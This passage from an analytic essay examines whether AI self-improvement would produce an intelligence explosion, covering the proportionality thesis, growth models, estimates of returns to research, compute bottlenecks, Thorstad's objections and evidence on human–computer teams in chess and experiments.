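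Chalmers offers some support for proportionality. Small differences in human ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing comparable. But a computer of Turing's time was not better than he was at designing computers. The example shows that a somewhat more able designer can achieve far more, but not that the thing designed will be proportionately better at design.

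A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences proposed a parallel to Good's argument. In it, a superteacher is someone whom people have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain limits how far this could go. AI design may well differ from teaching in both respects, but advocates have to show that it does, because Good's wording fits both cases equally well.

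Chalmers also argues that even if intelligence stopped rising soon after the human level, greater speed and numbers might have a similar effect. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a being could accomplish far more than any human, though perhaps it would not be as far beyond a human as a human is beyond a mouse. This fallback argument depends less on proportionality, but it supports only something close to a singularity.

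Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it. Later work on whether AI would keep improving itself, such as *Against the singularity hypothesis*, has focused more on the pace of growth.

### If intelligence is not one thing

The argument assumes that one scale can measure the intelligence of both people and machines. Many psychologists accept a "general intelligence" factor, *g*, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Critics reply that *g* is a statistical artefact, or that a pattern found in humans need not extend to machines.

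The choice of scale also affects the argument. Suppose four successive systems score 100, 200, 400 and 800, so that each improves on the last by 100%. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same systems score about 6.6, 7.6, 8.6 and 9.6, and the gains shrink from 15% to 13% to 12%. Chalmers therefore limits his argument to scales that fit people's ordinary sense of how much more intelligent one system is than another. That is reasonable for comparing a mouse with a human, but people have never had to compare two minds far beyond the human level.

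In a blog post called *The Betterness Explosion*, Hanson mocks the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can be improved. In his story, someone discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, and soon far surpasses everyone else. The story is absurd because there is no general skill of being better; people improve health, wealth and organisation through many separate discoveries. If "intelligence" is just a name for a large collection of mental skills, there may also be no theory that improves all of them at once.

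Hanson accepts all three of Chalmers's premises, according to Awret, but he doubts the importance of Good's feedback loop and bases his expectations more on long-run economic growth. He has also argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replies that IQ has risen by about three points a decade, a rate that would add only 90 points in 300 years.

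Chalmers answers the measurement problem by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires a capacity, G, that amplifies itself, and a capacity, H, that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H might be some kind of reasoning.

Let G(*x*) be system *x*'s level of this capacity, and G′(*x*) the highest level in any system *x* could create. Suppose that people can create a machine with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1. Suppose also that if one system in the series has *k* times the G of another, it has at least *k* times the other's G′. The first machine can then create a second with at least δ² times the human G, the second can create a third with at least δ³ times, and the *n*th machine has at least δⁿ times, which grows without limit as *n* increases. If a high enough G makes any level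 of H possible, then H rises without limit too.

This partly answers Hanson's parody, since programming, unlike betterness, is a definite skill that people can test. It also means that a system could start the process while still poor at most human jobs, as long as it was good enough at improving AI. The unevenness of current models is therefore less reassuring than it might seem.

But the argument still depends on the proportionality thesis, in the form of the requirement that G′ keep pace with G. And if improving AI takes many different skills, such as designing experiments, judging their results and building better hardware, rapid gains in programming alone may not be enough.

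The restated argument also makes the link between G and H a separate question. Chalmers finds it more plausible that a self-amplifying capacity would bring gains in science than in happiness or wisdom. He adds that G need not raise H directly, since a brilliant designer may be no happier than anyone else but still able to create happy beings if it chooses to. This matters for the welfare reading of a human-centred outcome, because an explosion in the ability to design minds would not by itself include any wish to make human lives go well.

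## When self-improvement would run away and when it would stall

Chalmers's argument requires each AI system to design a sufficiently better successor, but mostly leaves open how long each design takes. The same chain of improvements could pass every finite level of intelligence within a few years or gradually slow down, depending on the design times and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

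### Steps that get shorter

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, revisits. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI running on those computers then takes over the engineers' work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on:

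2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computing speed passes every finite level before the four years are up. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Now suppose that every doubling takes two years, perhaps because nobody can build a chip factory any faster. Speed is then 4 times its starting level after four years, 32 times after ten and 1,024 times after twenty. This is exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. AI does all the research in both cases, but better AI shortens the next step only in Solomonoff's. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

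### A model in which research feeds itself

Solomonoff's example ignores the possibility that each doubling takes more work than the last. Economists allow for this with the "semi-endogenous" growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the level of technology, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about half. The exponent β, greater than 0, represents ideas getting harder to find as technology advances, so with a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth slows. Jones attributes the steady growth of the past to a rising number of researchers.

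AI could supply the extra researchers itself. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, so L = CA. Substituting this into the model gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

An increase in A now brings in more researchers, by an amount that depends on λ, and makes the remaining problems harder, by an amount that depends on β. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers outweigh the added difficulty, and percentage growth speeds up. The ratio r = λ/β therefore has a threshold at 1. It measures the returns to research, meaning how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold but usually a different value. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 here and 1.1 by Ord's definition.

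An exponent of 2 makes the arithmetic easy, although it is just beyond Jones's limits on λ and β. If dA/dt = 0.5A² and A starts at 1, then A = 2/(2 − t), with t in years. A is 2 after one year, 20 after 1.9 years and 200 after 1.99 years, and it grows without bound as t approaches two. An exponential that started at the same rate would reach only 2.6 after 1.9 years.

Values of r closer to 1 give a much slower start. In every row of the next table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 50% a year, and λ is 0.6.

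| β | r | A after 1 year | A after 10 years | A after 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.62 | 42 | 367 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.65 | 148 | about 13,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.67 | 1,024 | about 10 trillion |

With r at 1.2, A becomes infinite after 20 years, yet the three systems would be hard to tell apart after only a year of measurements. With r at 0.8, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, but software still becomes 42 times as efficient in a decade. "Stalling" in this model means that percentage growth declines, so software can stall and still improve a great deal.

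A stands for efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but doesn't directly measure how intelligent that labour is. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, but without a singularity

In Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a finite-time singularity. Ord shows that this is specific to equations that raise A to a fixed power. Suppose AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of their population. Then dA/dt is proportional to A log A, and A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

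A growth equation dA/dt = f(A) leads to a singularity if the total time A needs to grow to infinity, which is the integral of 1/f(A), is finite. Starting from A = 1, that time is two years for f(A) = 0.5A², but it is infinite for f(A) = A log A.

A more important limitation of these equations is that they treat feedback as instantaneous. An AI system that discovers a better training method gains nothing from it until someone trains a model with it, which may take months. Ord therefore treats improvement as a series of separate rounds, each with its own generation time. A finite-time singularity then requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time and their improvements to add up to an infinite total. If no round can take less than, say, a day, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and A stays finite however much each round adds.

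The time each generation takes must also shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite. Generations that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up to an infinite time, while generations that take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on add up to about 1.6 years.

Two of Ord's examples show that progress can be very fast without a singularity and very slow for a long time with one. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. There is no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take about two units of time. In the second, the *n*th round takes slightly less time, 1/*n* to the power of 1.01, and adds only 1/*n* to A. This produces a singularity after about 100 units of time, but the first million rounds add only about 14 to A. A proof that AI cannot reach a mathematical singularity would therefore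 do little to reassure anyone worried about losing control of AI.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvements take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model, but they probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better training takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would start as an exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened each generation, and settle into a much faster exponential once generations could get no shorter. In this picture, growth would eventually level off near some limit on the technology.

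### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to estimate r for a "software intelligence explosion", in which the amount of hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. It then makes five adjustments:

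- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models;
- up to 4, for improvements made after the main training run;
- down to 3, because the supply of computing power for experiments would stop growing;
- down to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get new, larger hardware with its own easy discoveries;
- down to 1.2, because returns will probably worsen by 2030.

The resulting median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Several of the adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold, and Forethought acknowledges that they involve a good deal of subjective judgement.

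Forethought's simulation begins when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. At the median settings, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, and each doubling of software then takes about 3% less time than the last. If r stayed at 1.2, software would double infinitely many times in about 11 months. But Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress begins to slow.

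Forethought estimates a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Much of this compression comes from the initial jump in the pace of software progress. In the model, software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so software progress at eight times its former pace produces four years of overall progress in one year, even without further acceleration.

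In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating AI labour as one interchangeable quantity. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many necessary tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing power.

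An intelligence explosion needs both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster but then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the same limited supply of AI labour has to cover all of them.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to research for each kind of progress:

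- For efficiency, the estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency of AI on a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold, so the two rates nearly match.
- For capability, the estimate is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. It uses the "time horizon" of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

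Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for six uncertain inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. In the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, none of the simulations produce an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten or more.

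The estimates that Tadepalli compares fall on both sides of the threshold:

| Basis of the estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought: computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli: efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

These sources measure somewhat different things, so the table doesn't establish that the true value is slightly above 1. It does show that we can't tell from current data whether the value is above or below that threshold. Tadepalli's model also assumes that people always keep some research tasks and that feedback is instantaneous, so all its explosions end in the finite-time singularity that Ord considers unlikely.

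### The dispute over computing power

AI researchers have to test ideas by running experiments, which use computing power. Tadepalli leaves this out, although it may be one of the biggest obstacles to a software explosion. If the supply of computing power were fixed, millions of AI researchers might have to wait their turn to use it.

Economists describe such a situation with a formula for two inputs, here computing power K and research labour L:

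Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, and ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, no amount of labour can raise Y above 2^(−1/ρ). A ρ of −0.4, close to an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, limits the pace to about 6 times its present level. A ρ of −0.2 limits it to 32 times, and −0.1 to 1,024 times. There is no limit when ρ is zero, which is the value Forethought's simulation assumed.

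Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. Estimates from manufacturing typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital only about doubled, while an intelligence explosion would multiply AI labour many thousands of times. These estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more intelligent or faster. AI researchers could save computing power by designing better experiments, running them at a smaller scale and stopping them early. Better software also lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

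A sceptic can reply that software progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that better software doesn't increase the number of these that can be run. Forethought answers that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress has not slowed. This is a strong argument against a strict limit, although the number of researchers was also rising quickly then.

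*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research. It examines how much computing power each company used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The resulting measure is an "elasticity of substitution", where values above 1 mean that labour can make up for scarce computing power. Counting raw computing power gives an estimate of 2.58, which would permit an explosion. Counting experiments near the size of the largest models gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the paper's model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

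The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

Another problem is that software progress may depend partly on increasing the computing power used to train models, according to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. The essay gives a best guess that software improvements reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about tenfold each year, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 50-fold. That is faster than many earlier estimates and would raise r. But some innovations help more as training runs get larger. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.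 Much of the progress that appears to come from research may therefore come from larger training runs, and would stop if computing power were fixed. Better data may explain much of the remaining progress, and it is less clear that this would stop.

The Epoch essay leans against a software explosion, while Forethought considers one plausible, but their estimates are close. Forethought puts the probability of a roughly 100,000-fold improvement within a year at 10–40%, and the Epoch essay puts it at about 15%.

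### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes that its growth would then keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical limits constrain growth, and huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance.

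The demand for extraordinary evidence rests on how often rapid growth ends. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth that predicted an infinite population in 2026. That year is nearly over, and the population is a little over eight billion. Thorstad concludes that advocates must show both that growth is accelerating now and that it will continue to accelerate.

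Ord's partial answer is that a growth model can be useful over a limited range. Population growth, for example, accelerated for a very long time before it slowed. If AI levels off only after improving by many orders of magnitude, a model that eventually fails could still predict the growth that matters. But this shows only that an explosion is possible, and anyone who says it is likely still has to meet Thorstad's demand for evidence.

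Thorstad supports the claim about ideas with evidence from drugs and computer chips. Each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by devoting far more labour and capital to research.

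Measured by r, however, the record for chips is favourable to an explosion. Over those 43 years, research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. That puts r at roughly 5. Chip progress still did not run away, because people did the research and better chips did not automatically supply more people. Falling productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, and β already represents it in the growth models. Thorstad's objection works better as a warning that r itself may fall.

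His bottleneck argument is similar to the one about computing power. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. This is a good reason to doubt an unlimited explosion, but it is less reassuring about a limited one. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

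Thorstad's examples of physical limits mostly concern hardware. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. A software explosion would avoid these problems at first because it would use existing chips. Software has limits too, but Forethought estimates that it could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research. One reason is that a person learns over a lifetime with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation Forethought assumes for training such an AI. The rest of the estimate involves much more guesswork.

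Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has led at best to linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible.

For chess and Go, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program's rating rises linearly, those odds grow exponentially. Ord sees no agreed reason to prefer one scale to the other. This weakens Thorstad's evidence from games but does not affect the evidence from weather prediction, where forecasters care about the errors themselves.

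### What laboratories have measured

AI now does a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. To get this figure, it divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one.

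Agents now do a much larger share of researchers' daily work at OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Fortune (2026) reports that several teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers' technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities.

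None of these results measures compounding, which depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to outpace the growing difficulty of further improvement. AI's share of the work cannot exceed 100%, so its rise must eventually slow even if progress is exploding. The share also doesn't convert simply into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

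The amount of activity is an equally uncertain guide. eWeek points out that OpenAI has not shown that running its agents 3.1 times as much produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially. Staff opinions are not much more reliable. METR's (2026) review of an Anthropic risk report found that the company's employee survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

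METR later used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded in October 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly because it helps human researchers. This is the best available evidence that the feedback loop already has a large effect. But it is a single estimate of how much faster progress has become, while r concerns whether each further improvement will speed it up again.

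Even a series of such estimates could mislead, because a single invention by human researchers can look like the start of runaway self-improvement. Epoch AI found that the leading score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

A direct test would give an improved research system and its predecessor the same starting point and resources, then see which produces greater further gains. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress that an AI agent can become better at its tasks without becoming better at improving AI, and describe two experiments that tried to distinguish between these abilities.

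One experiment, on a system called AIDE², compared a research agent that AI had discovered with the original program that had been improving it. After three runs each, they scored about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show a difference. In the other, on a system called MetaRSI, the version with an upgraded method of improvement gained 26.2 points over five rounds, while the version without it gained 20.7. The upgrade made the system better at improving itself, but the gains still shrank from round to round in both versions.

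## The cybernetic singularity: joining human minds to computers

People already think with the help of computers, and some of them use that help to design better computers. This feedback loop between tools and intelligence does not require a machine that works alone. If human minds and computers became closely enough linked, the first superintelligence might be a person joined to a computer.

### From amplified selection to the merger

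W. Ross Ashby was a psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he argued that solving a problem largely means selecting the right option from a set. Machines can amplify the power to select, so he thought they could amplify intellectual power much as engines amplify physical power.

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist turned computer scientist, hoped in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that brains and computers would soon form a partnership able to "think as no human brain has ever thought". He expected the partnership to be temporary, lasting perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500, because he thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking.

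Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, described a feedback loop between people and their tools in a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. People's tools limit how well they can handle information, and this limits how well they can design new tools, so better tools should help people design even better ones. This is a form of the self-improvement that Good's paper described three years later, but with people inside the loop.

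Vinge turned the idea into a route to the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* argues that intelligence amplification (IA) is probably a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Building on existing human abilities should be easier than first working out what humans are and then making machines that reproduce all of it.

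This reasoning is less convincing now because it assumes that engineers have to understand the mind before they can build one, and machine learning has let them skip much of that step. Vinge also cited as a precedent the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive, crystalline kind of life. If that is what happened, the adjunct displaced the crystals, which makes the precedent less reassuring.

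According to *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, Kurzweil expects that by 2029 computers will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation. He expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to repair the body and handle communication by the late 2030s, and the singularity to arrive by 2045. The article describes the complete merger of humans and machines in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as a change of mind meant to make the idea more appealing, but a merger was already central to his 2005 book.

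The article's better objection is that Kurzweil assumes another technology will always be ready to continue an exponential trend when the current one reaches its limits. This assumption is a particular problem for the robots, because faster chips alone are not enough to get machines into capillaries. His dates also leave about a decade between machines matching people and people merging with them, long enough for an AI-driven singularity to come first.

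### Munkittrick's argument

The bioethics blogger Kyle Munkittrick (2011), in *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity*, left no such gap, because he did not think separate AI would get there at all. He was responding to the dispute that Stross's doubts about AI had set off. Both sides, he thought, had forgotten the human beings. His argument has three premises:

1. Humans and computers excel at different things. People are better at abstraction, invention, creativity and imagination, and computers are better at calculation, data analysis and retrieving information.
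2. A person working with a computer is far superior to either alone.
3. The interface between them will keep improving, until neither an outside observer nor the person can tell where the mind ends and the computer begins.

Munkittrick concludes that the blend of human minds and computers will become superintelligent, and he calls this event the cybernetic singularity. He considers smartphones the most advanced version of this blend so far, and he expects better interfaces to gradually connect the information on phones to the nervous system.

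Munkittrick compares the two partners to the hemispheres of the brain, with the computer as a logical left half and the person as a creative right half. Neuroscientists regard that popular division as a great oversimplification, but the argument works without it. However, the argument requires that computers not become good at the human half of the work, a premise Munkittrick only partly defends. If they do, the partnership may be only a stage, as Licklider expected.

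He claims several advantages for this route over AI:

- Nobody has to create, restrict or shut down a new artificial mind. Informed consent from the person being augmented is enough.
- Engineers do not have to reproduce imagination and creativity, which scientists barely understand.
- Gradual blending avoids the puzzles about identity that come with uploading, because people can come to regard each addition as part of themselves.
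- Early forms already exist, such as cochlear implants, bionic eyes and prosthetic limbs that give a sense of touch.
- There would be no sudden takeoff, no augmented person far ahead of the others, and always a human at the centre to make ethical decisions.

He also gives an economic reason to think a cybernetic singularity is more probable. Machines that do data-heavy work are obviously valuable, while machines that imitate what humans do naturally seem "pointless". The safety claims raise separate issues about augmented people. The other advantages matter only if the three premises hold.

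### What happened to chess teams

Munkittrick used chess as evidence for the second premise. Vinge had suggested in 1993 that tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, to encourage research on IA. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played the first major match of this kind, against Veselin Topalov. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but when each player had a computer, they drew 3–3.

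In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov explains that he wanted "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". The most famous result came in 2005, when two American amateurs running three computers beat grandmasters who also had strong machines, in an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov's verdict that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

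That advantage had faded by 2017, when an engine (a chess-playing program) won a large tournament of the same type and the best human–computer team came third.

Correspondence chess provides a longer record. Players have days for each move and may use engines freely, so every serious competitor is now a human–computer team. The International Correspondence Chess Federation's results in *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* show that wins quickly became scarce. Each player in these finals had 16 games.

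| World championship final | Years | Champion's result |
|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 6 wins, 10 draws |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 wins, 13 draws |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 wins, 14 draws |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten players shared the title |

Even the two wins in the 32nd final overstate the performance of the champion, Jon Edwards. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains that one followed an apparent clerical error and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The remaining 120 games produced only one ordinary decisive result. A post in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins in the next final.

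Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes what human players used to add to engine analysis. In one earlier game, he reached a position where a specialist book recommended castling, which leads to a draw. He instead found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines of the time to detect. Engines based on neural networks have since made such finds very rare. Edwards thinks the main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in a locked position. When he tried this in the world final, he took 37 moves to force one pawn advance. He then calculated that the next part of the plan would exceed the 50 moves the rules allow without a capture or a pawn move, and the game ended in a draw.

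A run of draws doesn't prove that people contribute nothing, because two excellent teams that never blunder would also draw. A better test would match a champion using their full set-up against a novice running the same engine on the same hardware. Still, the human contribution can now rarely decide a game. Human-computer teams did once beat both humans and computers playing alone, but that period lasted at most about two decades after Deep Blue's victory.

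### Teams outside chess

Researchers distinguish two ways in which a human–AI team can succeed. Augmentation means the team does better than the person alone, while synergy means it does better than either the person or the AI alone. Munkittrick's second premise requires synergy.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

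| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two working alone would have outperformed the team. The last two rows matter most for a singularity. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, AI alone 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73% and the team 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better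 at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

Simple arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose AI answers a share *p* of questions correctly and a person reviews every answer. Let *s* be the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer and *f* the chance that the person spoils a right one. The review helps only if

(1 − *p*)*s* > *pf*, or *s*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

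If an AI is right 73% of the time, a person reviewing its answers improves accuracy only if they are more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. The ratio has to exceed 19 if the AI is right 95% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who never changes an answer leaves accuracy unchanged.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly predate generative AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone built a system of AI agents that finds new studies of generative AI, reads them and updates the averages (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). By October 2026 it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included AI working alone, teams again did worse than whichever partner did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates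 overlap, so the results don't show that teamwork has got worse. Teams did relatively better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

Two other recent papers are more favourable to Munkittrick. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis to see how much chance people had to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy was about +0.30 when AI explained its advice and people received feedback, though the range of uncertainty included zero. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31.

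None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference. But the point is fair, because a person joined to a computer for years would have far more practice than a volunteer has in an hour. That practice would help less with questions beyond human ability, where there may be no quick way to find out which answer was right.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People averaged 55.5% alone. The stronger model, GPT-4o, scored 71% alone and raised people's scores by about 24 percentage points. The weaker model, a small version of Llama, scored 39% alone but raised people's scores by 16 points. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were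 not just copying its answers.

Conversation seems to matter here. When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an experiment in which people received fixed advice and could not reply, teams did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. They also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone, and that people who have it tend to be better at inferring what the AI knows.

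This is evidence of synergy, including with a model that was better than the average participant. But both models date from 2024, and a model that is right 71% of the time leaves a lot of room for improvement. On questions that newer models nearly always answer correctly, even a skilled collaborator would have little to add.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of sixty years of hopes for human–AI partnership, calls the mixed record a "performance paradox". The record is less paradoxical if synergy depends on whether the human or the AI is better at the task. The second premise was true of chess when Kasparov wrote about it and is probably still true of many jobs, but AI progress tends to make it false.

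### Is invention still a human preserve?

The partnership could last if there were something valuable that only people could do. Munkittrick wrote that, as far as he knew, computers could not do any "right-brain" thinking, and that he would love to be corrected. AI has recently solved famous open problems in mathematics, which contradicts his claim because finding a proof that had escaped people for decades is invention by any ordinary standard.

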